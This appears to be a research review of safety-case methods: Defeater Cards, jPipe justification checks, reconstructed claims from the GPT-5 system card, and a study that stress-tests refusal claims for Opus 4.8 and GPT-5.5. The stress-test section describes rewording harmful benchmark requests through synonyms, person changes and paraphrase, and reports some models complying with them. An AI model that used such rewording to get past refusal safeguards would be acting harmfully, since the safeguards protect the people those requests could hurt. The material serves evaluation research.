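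QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, but it never clarified its role and did not read the reports. An independent reviewer adds little without the time and expertise to examine the evidence and some reason to look for faults. The reviewer should also see the evidence that the author left out. Otherwise, they can check whether the argument is valid, but not whether the author selected the evidence fairly.

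Another response is to build the search for faults into the argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) discusses this idea in connection with an approach called Assurance 2.0. Whoever writes the argument looks for defeaters, which are reasons it might be wrong, and tries to answer each one. Reviewers can add more, and the document keeps their challenges and the replies.

For the Nimrod, one such defeater would have been that fuel might overflow during refuelling and reach the hot duct. An engineer could have answered it by showing that fuel could not get there, or that it could not ignite if it did. The aircraft's 30 years of flying would not have answered it, because they did not rule out either event. Having to answer a specific defeater can therefore keep an author from relying on general reassurance.

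However, somebody still has to think of the defeaters, and a biased author may think only of easy ones. Gohar and colleagues call doing this deliberately "defeater hacking". An author might list and answer many minor doubts but omit the one that matters, and the argument would then look more rigorous than one with no defeaters at all.

Authors can also state how confident they are in each claim. A system may depend on many claims at once, and a reader who finds each one convincing can easily become too confident in the conclusion. Suppose that a safety argument needs ten claims to be true, and that each has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are true is

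$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

An argument made entirely of strong claims would then have about a 40% chance of containing a false one. This calculation assumes that the claims are independent, which real claims rarely are, and the 95% usually has to come from someone's judgement. Gohar and colleagues warn that authors can manipulate confidence figures to make an argument look more rigorous than it is. The figures are probably most useful for showing which claims are weakest. Even one sentence saying that 40% of the hazards were still open would have improved the Nimrod safety case.

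### Whether structured arguments help reviewers

There is little evidence that reviewers find more flaws in a structured argument than in ordinary prose. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes a related experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of the argument. Such an effect would matter to authors choosing a notation, but it would not show that reviewers detect more errors.

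A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could insert known flaws into a safety case, such as an unsupported claim or a test of the wrong software version. They would give one group of reviewers a diagram and another the same content in prose, then compare how many flaws each group found, how many false alarms it raised, and how long it took. A third group could receive only the evidence, as in a descriptive card, to show whether the argument helps reviewers find flaws or only persuades them that the system is safe.

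Without such results, the main guide is practitioners' experience, which is mixed. A diagram may make a missing reason easier to notice, but Kelly, who favours safety cases, warns that complex, coloured diagrams can dazzle both their makers and their viewers. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN drawings that were yards long, which may be no easier to review than a thick report.

### Defeater Cards

Gohar and colleagues at Iowa State University propose a standard form for recording defeaters, partly inspired by model cards. In their view, engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and often fail to record who raised one, why it mattered, or what became of it. Some defeaters in the literature are so vague that they amount to "unless it doesn't work".

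To design the form, Gohar and colleagues collected 46 papers on defeaters and on documentation in related fields. Two of them coded the papers separately and then resolved their differences. The team derived 16 criteria from the papers and their own experience, such as recording how the defeater was found and what risk remains after the response. A Defeater Card has an identifier, a version, a date and a status, followed by six questions. One example concerns a small drone that flies beyond its operator's sight.

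| Question | What the card records | Entry in the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The claim under challenge, the defeater and its source | The claim is that the drone reliably detects nearby hazards in the air. When its sensors disagree, it may alternate between "avoid" and "ignore". |
| Why? | Reasons, assumptions and severity | The argument assumes that several sensors make detection more reliable, but poorly calibrated sensors can make matching errors. In two of eight test flights, the drone took evasive action late. |
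| Who? | The expertise of the people involved, and any tools used | Specialists in safety assurance, machine perception and drone regulation |
| When? | Trigger, frequency and stage of development | Glare near the horizon or partial cloud, in 15% of 100 test missions |
| Where? | The component and the operating conditions | The detection system, in daytime flights with mixed visibility |
| How? | The response, its limits and the remaining risk | Keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This is not possible on every drone, and the system may still miss another aircraft. |

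The drone card is more useful than a note saying that detection might fail, because a maintenance engineer who joined the project later could see which part to check and in what weather. The card also shows what remains unsolved. Its response deals with glare, but radar clutter can also make the sensors disagree, and the defeater's status is still "Open".

The example also shows that a form cannot guarantee traceability, the ability to follow a claim to its evidence. Gohar and colleagues label the challenged claim G1.2 in their discussion of the drone, but on the card it is labeled C3.2 and worded slightly differently. This is a small slip, but in a safety case with hundreds of claims, a wrong label could send a reviewer to the wrong claim.

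Gohar and colleagues evaluated the cards in two case studies, one of the drone and one of a molecular circuit made of DNA that might one day help to deliver drugs. They report that the cards brought out assumptions that were implicit in the original arguments. They also released 12 more cards covering seven safety-critical systems. The case studies show that the form can fit very different technologies, but not that it helps reviewers, because Gohar and colleagues did not compare reviewers with and without the cards. They leave user studies to future work.

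Gohar and colleagues recommend starting with systems that one team develops and another maintains, where a written record of past doubts is probably most useful. Completing the cards takes time, however, and they acknowledge that teams could end up filling them in merely to comply. The Nimrod's hazard log already had a status field, which correctly listed H73 as "Open". A more detailed card would have helped only if someone with the authority to act had read it.

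### What frontier-AI safety cases leave out

Researchers who write safety cases for the most capable AI models often cite how safety cases are used in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) conclude that AI researchers have adopted the notation and general idea but neglected much of the work that should support them.

Their main criticism is that AI safety cases often start too late. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case early in development and maintain it until the system goes out of service. In AI, the argument often begins with a finished model and is about whether the developer may release it. The safety cases that Clymer and colleagues describe, for example, cover a particular "deployment window". Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering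 decisions throughout their development. Tests such as firing birds into an engine are only part of the argument.

For an AI model, evidence from earlier stages could include a decision to remove material on biological weapons from the training data, or a decision about whether to use a more capable architecture whose reasoning people cannot follow. If developers start the safety case after training, it can describe the consequences of such decisions but cannot influence them.

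Habli, a co-author of *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also co-wrote the defence of safety cases that rejects the "end of development" criticism. That criticism is much more accurate for AI. It also fits the Nimrod, whose safety case came more than 30 years after the first aircraft entered service. For old systems, McDermid and Kelly recommend looking for present hazards rather than trying to reconstruct the safety case that engineers should have written during design.

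Feakins and colleagues also find too little of the risk assessment that should precede a safety argument. Safety engineers first define the system and its setting, then identify hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and hazardous events, which can cause that harm. On the Nimrod, a hot duct close to fuel was a hazard, and a fire there would be a hazardous event. Safety engineers also assess and control the risk of each event, decide what level is acceptable, and keep monitoring it. The safety argument then explains and justifies this work. If a developer doesn't search for hazards, its argument may be sound for every danger it covers and still miss the one that causes an accident.

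Some AI safety cases also lack an argument linking the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues cite a template by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute in which evidence directly supports the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no explanation of why that evidence is enough. Descriptive system cards have the same gap, but the template's diagram makes the evidence look like part of an argument.

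Feakins and colleagues are also concerned that AI researchers may undervalue evidence about organisations. They read a paper on open problems by Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a developer's culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest instead that the more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety may depend on the people who build and monitor it. The Nimrod's history supports this view, since budget cuts and poor supervision undermined the safety case long before the fire.

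One objection from Feakins and colleagues is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers should consider "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that the MOD considered and rejected risk cases, and that these were originally meant to replace safety cases. But Haddon-Cave's Risk Case was a slimmer, renamed safety case, while the kind Clymer and colleagues suggest is presumably a separate argument that the system is dangerous. The MOD's rejection of Haddon-Cave's version is therefore little reason to reject theirs, which could supply some of the independent challenge that the Nimrod lacked.

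Ryan Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, has raised an objection similar to Leveson's. He thinks writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects", meaning it makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers his concern only if the developer also looks for evidence against its own conclusion, and starting earlier does not ensure that. A team may even become more reluctant to abandon its conclusion the longer it works on a safety case.

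## Published model and system cards redrawn as claims with evidence

When a developer hasn't written a safety argument, outsiders can take its published model or system card, pick out the claims, and diagram the argument the card seems to make. Software engineers at McMaster University in Canada and Université Côte d'Azur in France have done this for four cards, including the one for GPT-5. Their diagrams show several weaknesses in the GPT-5 card, but OpenAI would probably not make at least two of the claims they attribute to it.

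### Cards as sets of countermeasures

Khuu and colleagues first proposed redrawing model cards as claims with evidence in *Model Cards for Responsible AI: Stop Carding, Start Modelling*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering. They see AI developers' safety work as closer to what software engineers call validation (testing whether a product does what it should) than to assurance (giving good reasons for confidence that it will not cause harm). They wanted to borrow argument models from safety engineering, along with reusable argument templates and ways to process arguments automatically.

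One paper treats a model card as a description of the countermeasures that make a model safe to use. It applies this approach to the cards for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI; Claude 3, a model family from Anthropic; and Gemma 3n, a small model from Google. The paper reports that the cards contain recurring templates, which justification diagrams can express, and that software can then warn a developer when the evidence no longer supports a claim.

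A template is an argument with blanks to fill in. In the GPT-5 card, for example, benchmarks and expert red teaming recurred often enough that Khuu and colleagues call them justification patterns. A hypothetical template for both might have the conclusion "[this countermeasure] keeps [this harm] below [this limit]", with one blank underneath for a benchmark result and another for a red-team report. If a developer had run only the benchmark, any reader could see that the red-team blank was empty.

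Templates can also spread a weakness. The invented template has no field for explaining why the benchmark resembles real use, so everyone who used it would probably leave that explanation out.

### How jPipe turns a diagram into checks

The McMaster engineers draw their diagrams with a tool called jPipe, which Mosser, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) describe in *Creating and Operationalizing Justification Models Using jPipe*. It has only four elements: evidence, strategies, sub-conclusions and a conclusion. Mosser and colleagues call it a "poor man's language" for ordinary software developers who would find full safety-case notations too complicated.

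Their worked example is a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. The conclusion is that the author can share it with others. This requires that the code runs from top to bottom, since some authors put the results first and the code that produces them last, and that the code follows the usual style rules. The process has six steps:

1. The author writes the argument as a short text file, which names each element and states which element supports which.
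2. The jPipe compiler turns the text into a diagram and reports errors and inconsistencies.
3. If the author is filling in a template, which jPipe calls a pattern, the compiler rejects the file until every blank has a concrete justification.
4. If two people have written separate arguments, such as one about reproducibility and one about code quality, the compiler can merge them.
5. The author attaches a command to a strategy. For the strategy of checking the order of the code, the command runs an existing program that inspects notebooks.
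6. The compiler generates a script for GitHub Actions, a service that can run commands whenever somebody changes a project.

In a master's report at McMaster, Patel worked out how to write the attached commands. Each piece of evidence or strategy can have a probe, which checks a condition, or an operation, which performs an action, plus the result the author expects. If the actual result differs, the check fails.

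The diagram that Khuu and colleagues drew for fairness is small enough to show the idea. A grey box at the top holds the conclusion, an orange hexagon underneath holds the strategy, and a blue square at the bottom holds the BBQ bias result. In jPipe's text form, it would look roughly like this:

```
justification fairness {
  evidence   bbq   is "BBQ benchmark result"
  strategy   bench is "Benchmarking model biases"
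  conclusion fair  is "GPT-5 is fair"

  bbq   supports bench
  bench supports fair
}
```

A check in Patel's format could then go in a second file. The probe and the threshold of 0.90 are invented:

```
implementation checks of fairness {
  implements bbq {
    probe is score_at_least("bbq_result", 0.90)
    expectation is true
  }
}
```

Suppose a new version of the model scores 0.87. The probe returns false, so the evidence no longer supports the strategy, and without the strategy nothing supports the conclusion. The developer learns the same day that the fairness claim needs attention. With an ordinary card, somebody would have to remember that page 40 relied on a test the new model had failed.

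Writing the probe also forces the author to choose a threshold. OpenAI could publish a BBQ score without deciding which scores count as fair, but an automated check of the score requires a cutoff. An author could avoid choosing one by checking only that a result exists. Many of the probes in Patel's examples work this way, such as one that confirms that a folder is present. That is often enough for building software, but a safety claim checked this way would pass with any score.

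### What a failed check means

A failed check does not show that the claim is false. In the invented explosives example, the developer claimed that the classifier missed at most 1 in 100 harmful requests, because it had missed none of 300. Suppose that the next version misses one. To find the new upper bound on the miss rate $p$, set the chance of at most one miss in $n$ requests to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

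For $n = 300$, this gives a bound of about 1.6%, so the test no longer supports the claim of 1%. But the classifier missed only about 0.33% of the requests, and the claim may well still be true. The developer could repair the classifier, weaken the claim, or run a larger test. A test of 473 requests with at most one miss would support the original claim.

Automation makes it cheap to repeat a test, which creates another problem. A classifier that misses exactly 1 in 100 requests has about a 4.9% chance of a clean run on 300. If the developer tries 20 fresh sets of 300 requests, the chance of at least one clean run is

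$$1 - (1 - 0.049)^{20} \approx 0.63$$

A developer could support almost any claim that was not too far from the truth by rerunning the check until it passed and keeping only the pass. To prevent this, the tool would have to keep every run.

Checks of this sort don't test whether the evidence supports the claim. If BBQ is a poor measure of fairness, the probe will still pass. A jPipe file also has no element for scope, so the author has to state any limit on version, language or users in the wording of the claim. If someone changes the model and leaves the old result file in place, the probe reads the old score and passes. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) addresses when developers may reuse old evidence and includes a "fail-closed" release gate, which blocks release unless the required conditions hold.

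Outsiders cannot run most of these checks because they have the published card but not the developer's test results in machine-readable form. Tracking changes to the card's text is a poor substitute. ConductAtlas (2026), which monitors companies' published documents, detected a revision to OpenAI's web page for the GPT-5 card on 27 August 2026. OpenAI had reformatted the header and added a link to a related article, but no safety claim had changed. It would be more worrying if a claim lost its support while its wording stayed the same, which a text tracker would not detect.

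*jPipe Runner*, by Mosser, Lyu and Lacroix, presents a program that executes a justification file, with the checks written as Python modules. Few people seem to use it so far. In April 2026, devops-actions (2026), a catalogue of add-ons for GitHub Actions, listed two repositories that used it.

### The claims in the GPT-5 system card

OpenAI published the GPT-5 card in August 2025. The card covers six models and configurations, but most of its detail is about two of them, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main.

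Khuu and colleagues had two annotators read it, one with experience in AI safety and one in machine learning. They looked for claims, which the team defined as statements about what the system can or cannot do, or about a threat that OpenAI had mitigated. A third expert, a specialist in requirements and safety-critical systems, then joined them to reach agreement. They met for about 10 hours over three weeks and agreed on 74 claims.

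The annotators then worked backwards from the claims to requirements, which are statements of what a system must do. After merging similar ones and rewording others, the team had 22. Many claims related to several requirements at once, so the 74 claims have 167 links to requirements in total. Some requirements have many more claims behind them than others:

| Requirement, as Khuu and colleagues worded or summarised it | Label | Claims |
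|---|---|---|
| Little to no chemical or biological capability | R14 | 29 |
| A proper safeguard architecture | R15 | 14 |
| Maximise self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope | R22 | 10 |
| Less deceptive behaviour than earlier models | R9 | 8 |
| Fewer hallucinations than earlier models | R8 | 4 |
| Research on emotional dependency and psychological distress | R5 | 3 |
| Support for many languages | R11 | 1 |
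| GPT-5 shall be fair | R20 | 1 |

Khuu and colleagues see a significant imbalance in the share of claims about chemical and biological capability, which is 29 claims, or 39% of the total (they give it as nearly 38%). Such an imbalance can be sensible, because a weapon that could kill thousands of people warrants more coverage than support for another language.

The number of claims can also differ from the number of pieces of evidence, though Khuu and colleagues sometimes use "claims" and "evidence" for the same count. For example, emotional dependency has three claims, but they found that the card describes only an intention to do research and gives no evidence that directly supports the requirement. Nobody could test the requirement, because it does not specify how the model should behave.

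That gap matters because of a lawsuit filed in the same month, *Raine v. OpenAI*, which alleges that ChatGPT encouraged 16-year-old Adam Raine to take his own life. OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations. Khuu and colleagues say that Raine had used GPT-4, so the GPT-5 card cannot answer questions about his case. OpenAI could have used the card to show what had changed for users in distress, but on this requirement it mostly promised further work.

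Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models. These include the requirements on jailbreaks, hallucinations, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and deception. Someone who turned the nine into jPipe checks would have to update the comparison with every release. A model that was safer than its predecessor but less safe than the one before that would still pass.

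Khuu and colleagues derived every requirement from something in the card, so the diagram alone cannot reveal a danger that OpenAI left out entirely. An outside list of risks can reveal such omissions. For example, they sorted the requirements using a taxonomy of AI risks from MIT. One of its domains covers socioeconomic and environmental harm, but none of the 22 requirements is about the environment.

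Khuu and colleagues also used the taxonomy to count requirements by topic. More than a quarter concerned privacy and security, while only one (4.5%) concerned misinformation, so they asked whether the card covers misinformation well enough. The count is weak evidence of a gap, because it depends on how finely the team divided each topic. For example, jailbreaks and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model reads) each have their own requirement, but chemical and biological weapons share one.

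### Half the evidence comes from safeguards

Khuu and colleagues drew a larger diagram for R14, which in full requires "little to no" chemical or biological capability and performance similar to or lower than that of previous models. OpenAI discusses chemical and biological capability together in the card, but dividing the diagram into a branch for each showed how differently OpenAI had treated them.

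The chemical branch has one assessment against a threshold, plus the sub-conclusion that the safeguards are in place and work. The biological branch relies on the same sub-conclusion but has three more strategies, all about whether the model gives "uplift", meaning real help to someone trying to make a weapon. If the safeguards failed, the chemical claim would have much less support left than the biological one.

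Half of the evidence in the diagram supports the safeguards sub-conclusion. Khuu and colleagues conclude that OpenAI depends strongly on one kind of countermeasure and that a failure of that countermeasure would probably cause irreparable damage. The proportion is only a rough guide, since one test report could count as one item or as five, and a single strong test may be better evidence than several weak ones. The dependence is easier to see, because both branches lead to the same box.

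Outside experts are another main source of support. Besides its own security teams, OpenAI used the companies Gray Swan and FAR.AI and government institutes in the United States and Britain. But in one place the card refers only to "12 independent PhD experts", without naming them or explaining why they are unnamed. OpenAI may have had a good reason to withhold the names of people who work on dangerous material, but it could still have described their fields and experience to help readers judge their work.

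Khuu and colleagues raise a similar concern about benchmarks. OpenAI created some of its benchmarks with outside experts, and much of the benchmark content is confidential, as is the test code. Some secrecy is unavoidable because publishing questions about making pathogens would be dangerous. Khuu and colleagues compare the situation with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed its cars to cheat in tests. They present no evidence that OpenAI did anything similar, so the comparison shows only why a reader might want an independent organisation to repeat the tests.

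The diagram contains an error that no software would catch. The evidence given for the strategy "Evaluating bio uplift capabilities for expert users" is that GPT-5 has a special model for trusted expert users, but the existence of such a model is not an evaluation. If that model has looser safeguards than the normal one, it could even be a defeater, since a dangerous person might gain access to it. The strategy would still appear complete in jPipe because it has evidence.

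### Requirements that share evidence

Seven claims in the card each support the same eight requirements. These seven are less than a tenth of all the claims, but they provide 56 of the 167 links, or about a third. If they all lost their support, the eight requirements would be left with far fewer claims:

| Requirement | Label | All claims | Without the shared seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard architecture | R15 | 14 | 7 |
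| Less disallowed content | R3 | 12 | 5 |
| Safer overall than earlier models | R13 | 12 | 5 |
| Classifying messages from safe to unsafe | R2 | 11 | 4 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | R6 | 11 | 4 |
| No exposure of personal information | R18 | 10 | 3 |
| Resistance to prompt injection | R7 | 9 | 2 |
| Refusing to help plan violent attacks | R12 | 9 | 2 |

Nine claims support the prompt injection requirement, but seven of them also support the other requirements. A reader who goes through the card section by section could easily count the same support eight times. According to Khuu and colleagues, some overlaps extend to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks, so a change in one claim can affect up to ten requirements.

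Requirements that share evidence can all lose their support at once. If eight independent requirements each have a 95% chance of being met, the chance that all eight are met is only about 66%. If all eight instead depend entirely on one piece of evidence that has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all are supported is 95%, but there is a 5% chance that none are. Losing support for all eight may be worse for safety than a few scattered failures, because countermeasures meant to compensate for each other would become unreliable together.

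Several claims can reasonably share evidence, since a good test of a safeguard may well show something about jailbreaks, violent content and personal information. The practical problem is tracing which claims rely on each result, and jPipe could help with this. If one result supported eight requirements in the file, a failed check on that result would flag all eight.

But the overlap may partly come from how the researchers worded their requirements. Khuu and colleagues acknowledge that several could describe different sides of the same concern. For instance, a jailbreak is often an attempt to obtain disallowed content, so any claim about one is likely to support a claim about the other. With different wording, they might have found four or five requirements that share evidence instead of eight.

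### When the reconstructed claim is wrong

Khuu and colleagues inferred the 22 requirements from OpenAI's card and describe them as implicit in it. They linked each claim to the original text and published the material, so another team can check their work. They also settled the meaning of ambiguous words. The card defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, so they did not count the bias result as evidence about deception. They took a definition of sycophancy from Wikipedia because the card did not define it.

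The paper does not report how often the two annotators agreed before the meetings. Even perfect agreement would show only that the annotators read the card the same way, which might not be how OpenAI meant it.

R14 is the most important test of the method because it has the most claims. It requires GPT-5 to have little or no chemical or biological capability. But in the card, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High capability in this area as a precaution. High is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. OpenAI activated the safeguards for that level, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5 System Card* (2026) also describes gpt-5-thinking as having active safeguards on biological and chemical topics.

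A developer that believed its model had little or no such capability would have little need for these safeguards. OpenAI seems to be arguing roughly that the model might be capable of giving dangerous help, so safeguards must prevent users from getting it. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, R14 is an argument from inability, while OpenAI was mainly making an argument from control. Khuu and colleagues seem to assume an argument from control themselves when they warn of irreparable damage if the safeguards fail, since that failure would do little harm if the model had almost no dangerous capability.

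The corrected claim changes which gaps are serious. Half of the evidence concerns safeguards, which seems out of place under R14 because a safeguard does not make a model less capable. Under an argument from control, that evidence is the main support, so the important question is whether the testers tried hard enough to get past the safeguards.

The chemical branch has only one capability assessment, which would be weak evidence that the model lacks chemical capability. This weakness matters less if OpenAI has already assumed that the model may be dangerous. A reviewer should then ask whether the safeguard tests included enough chemical requests.

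R22 seems backwards because it requires GPT-5 to "maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". Self-improvement here means the ability to speed up AI research, including work on better versions of the model itself. The Preparedness Framework tracks this ability as a possible source of severe harm, and Khuu and colleagues connect R22 with the framework's Tracked Categories. The words "within a defined scope" may be meant as a limit, but a company that tracks a capability as a risk would not normally make maximising it a safety requirement.

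This error could reverse the meaning of the evidence. Suppose a model completes 5% of a set of AI research tasks, and the developer would consider 50% dangerous. The 5% score is good evidence that the model is below the danger level, but it would count as a failure if the claim were that the developer has maximised self-improvement. In jPipe, the person writing the probe would have to choose between "at least" and "at most", and with R22 as a guide they would probably choose "at least". The automatic check would then reject a safer model and accept a more dangerous one. Because ten claims support R22, a reader could also conclude that OpenAI had documented at length its success at something it was monitoring as a danger.

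The cybersecurity requirement, R21, has a milder version of the problem. It requires GPT-5 to refuse operational help with cyberattacks, but a capability assessment measures what a model can do, not whether it will refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model, released seven months after GPT-5, as the company's first general-purpose model with mitigations for High cyber capability. OpenAI was therefore probably arguing that GPT-5 was not capable enough at cyberattacks to need such mitigations, and refusal tests would not have been the right evidence for that claim.

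Anyone who reconstructs an argument from a descriptive document has to decide how strong to make the conclusion, and a stronger conclusion leaves more gaps in the argument. Khuu and colleagues attribute to OpenAI the claim "GPT-5 is fair", and one benchmark, BBQ, cannot support a claim that broad. They also cite Jin and colleagues, who found that BBQ needed new questions to capture biases specific to Korean culture. But perhaps OpenAI meant only that GPT-5 scores about as well on BBQ as similar models do. The result would support that modest claim, but the card would then contain no real claim about fairness.

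Khuu and colleagues say that researchers would need to interview the people who write the cards to learn whether they agree with the requirements. Interviews would be the best test of R14 and R22, although a developer that has seen the list of gaps may prefer whichever reading removes them. Until then, researchers could draw the argument twice, once with a strong conclusion and once with a modest one, and give most weight to gaps that appear in both versions. The complaint about chemical capability tests would then carry much less weight. The 12 unnamed experts and the confidential benchmarks would still be a problem, because a reader needs to know who did the testing and how, whatever OpenAI meant to prove.

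## Testing the claims in two system cards

Khuu and colleagues found 74 claims in the GPT-5 card but worked only from the document. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), Moshood, Bolante and two colleagues, all at Oregon State University, tested claims against the models themselves. They treated statements from the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as specifications, meaning descriptions of behaviour that a tester can check a product against. Their method, LEST, produced counterexamples to six of the nine claims they could test for refusals, but the evidence against five of those six rests on just two answers from Claude.

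### From statements to tests

The study covers mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and fairness and bias. A program picked out the relevant sections of each card and extracted 178 candidate statements. Three of the researchers then judged each one and settled disagreements by majority vote. They counted statements about the model's behaviour or results as claims, but not plans or descriptions of test methods. This left 56 safety claims, 31 about Opus 4.8 and 25 about GPT-5.5.

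The program found 10 of the 15 sections that the researchers considered relevant. The five it missed had no claims that a refusal test could check, so they would not have changed the later results. Moshood and colleagues did not fully measure how many claims the program missed elsewhere.

They called a claim prompt-testable if somebody could write prompts whose answers would be evidence for or against it. Twenty-nine of the 56 claims met this condition. They took their prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and kept 97 that fitted the three subjects and that a safe model should refuse.

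A prompt on the same subject as a claim does not necessarily test it. For example, a request for help with hurting somebody does little to test whether a model notices that a user is in distress. A prompt therefore counted as a test only if at least two of the three researchers agreed that it tested the specific behaviour in the claim. Only 17 of the 29 claims had such a prompt, so running all 97 prompts would leave the other 12 claims untested.

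Refusal is also the wrong test for many claims. For example, one claim in the study was that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so compliance would confirm it. The researchers judged refusal the right test for 11 of the 29 claims, and nine of those had a suitable prompt.

| Decision | Result | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement a claim? | 56 of 178 | 0.912 |
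| Can prompting test the claim? | 29 of 56 | 0.856 |
| Does a benchmark prompt exercise it? | 17 of 29 | 0.637 |
| Is refusal the right test? | 11 of 29 | 0.457 |
| Is an apparent failure genuine? | 19 of 312 | 0.557 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If annotators agree 78% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.56. The researchers agreed almost completely about what a claim is, but much less about the last two decisions in the table. Those two decisions largely determine how many claims the models appear to violate.

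Judging compliance is hard for other teams too. *MUSE* (2026), which presents a platform for safety tests, reports that two people judging whether answers complied fully agreed with a kappa of 0.56. Grouping partial with full compliance raised it to 0.69. Moshood and colleagues had no category for partial compliance, though their reviewers could answer "unclear".

### From 312 apparent failures to 19

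With the original wording, Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 requests and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Moshood and colleagues then used a program to reword the requests in seven ways. It could:

- replace words with near-synonyms
- insert an adjective or adverb
- delete one
- change the first person to the third
- change the third person to the first
- paraphrase the whole request
- replace the social group in the request with another

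The program could apply several changes in a row. It discarded results that were ungrammatical, unnatural or nearly identical to the original. It also discarded results whose meaning had drifted too far, except when it had swapped the social group. After a further selection for variety, 1,836 reworded prompts remained. The program had no access to the models' answers, so this was a weaker test than an attack in which someone keeps adjusting a request until it works.

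Three automated judges labelled each answer as a refusal or compliance, and the majority label counted. In 312 cases, a model that had refused the original request seemed to comply with a reworded one.

Human reviewers then checked all 312 cases. In 159, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so answering was not a failure. The intent remained in 88 cases and was unclear in 47, and the reviewers could not agree on the other 18. When they examined the answers in the 135 cases where the intent remained or was unclear, they found genuine compliance in only 19, or 6.1% of the original 312. All 19 came from prompts that had kept their harmful intent.

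In a separate sample of 150 reworded prompts, 89% had kept the harmful intent, compared with 28% of the apparent failures. The gap arises because a well-behaved model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, so prompts that have lost their harmful intent show up as apparent failures. Even if a tester checks a general sample of prompts and finds most of them sound, most of the recorded failures can still be false.

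The fairness prompts produced most of the false alarms, accounting for 209 of the 312 apparent failures but only five of the 19 genuine ones. For the other two subjects, the researchers used one of the automated judges to remove reworded prompts that no longer looked harmful. They skipped this step for fairness because the judge was rejecting some harmful prompts.

Running the test again would not have exposed these errors, because a judge that mistakes a harmless answer for compliance once will probably do so again. Moshood and colleagues repeated each of the 312 prompts four times, and the judges labelled about 80% of the new answers as compliance.

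Other research also gives reasons to distrust automated judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's answers become less reliable with other models and defences. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at recognising explicit harms, such as violence, than unsafe financial advice.

Judges can also miss failures. Every grader with 7 to 9 billion parameters tested in *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) underreported compliance, and the reported rate on one set of answers was 0.0% even though human annotators found plenty. Moshood and colleagues acknowledge that they reviewed only the cases their judges had flagged, which by their counts left about 3,100 answers to reworded prompts unchecked. If the judges had missed compliance in 1% of these, the total number of failures would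 rise from 19 to 50.

### What the 19 failures contradict

Moshood and colleagues traced each genuine failure to the claims its original prompt tested, counting only claims about the model that had failed. The number of failures is a poor indicator of the number of contradicted claims.

| Model and subject | Apparent failures | Genuine failures | Claims tested for refusals | Claims contradicted |
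|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, mental health | 15 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8, violent content | 23 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8, fairness | 88 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, mental health | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, violent content | 20 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, fairness | 121 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

One answer about mental health accounts for four of the six contradicted claims. Opus 4.8 failed six times on violent content without contradicting either claim in that area, presumably because the prompts it failed tested neither. At least 10 of the 19 failures contradict no claim. The finding that six of nine claims were contradicted therefore depends heavily on which sentences the developers wrote.

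GPT-5.5 had 11 genuine failures and Opus 4.8 had eight, but GPT-5.5 had only one contradicted claim, while Opus 4.8 had five. The researchers found no claims about mental health or fairness in GPT-5.5's card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) does report mental health tests, including a score of 0.937 for self-harm, but mostly in a table with little explanation of what the scores establish. When a developer publishes scores without making claims about them, a method like LEST has nothing to contradict. Ranking developers by contradicted claims would therefore reward those that claim least.

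A single failure is also weaker evidence against a claim about a rate. In Anthropic's card, 99.05% of Opus 4.8's answers to single prompts about suicide and self-harm were harmless when the model had no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation). Moshood and colleagues, also using no system prompt, sent the model 474 reworded versions of mental health prompts it had refused. At Anthropic's rate, four or five failures would be expected, and the reviewers confirmed one. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ and the judges may have missed failures. But if any of the four contradicted claims was only that the model usually responds safely, one bad answer does not contradict it.

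### No counterexample observed

Moshood and colleagues found no genuine failure for the other three claims, which they report as "no counterexample observed" rather than verified. They report the two refusal claims with no suitable prompt as "not covered". A card that marked all five as having no known failures would be accurate, but readers could not tell which claims anyone had tested.

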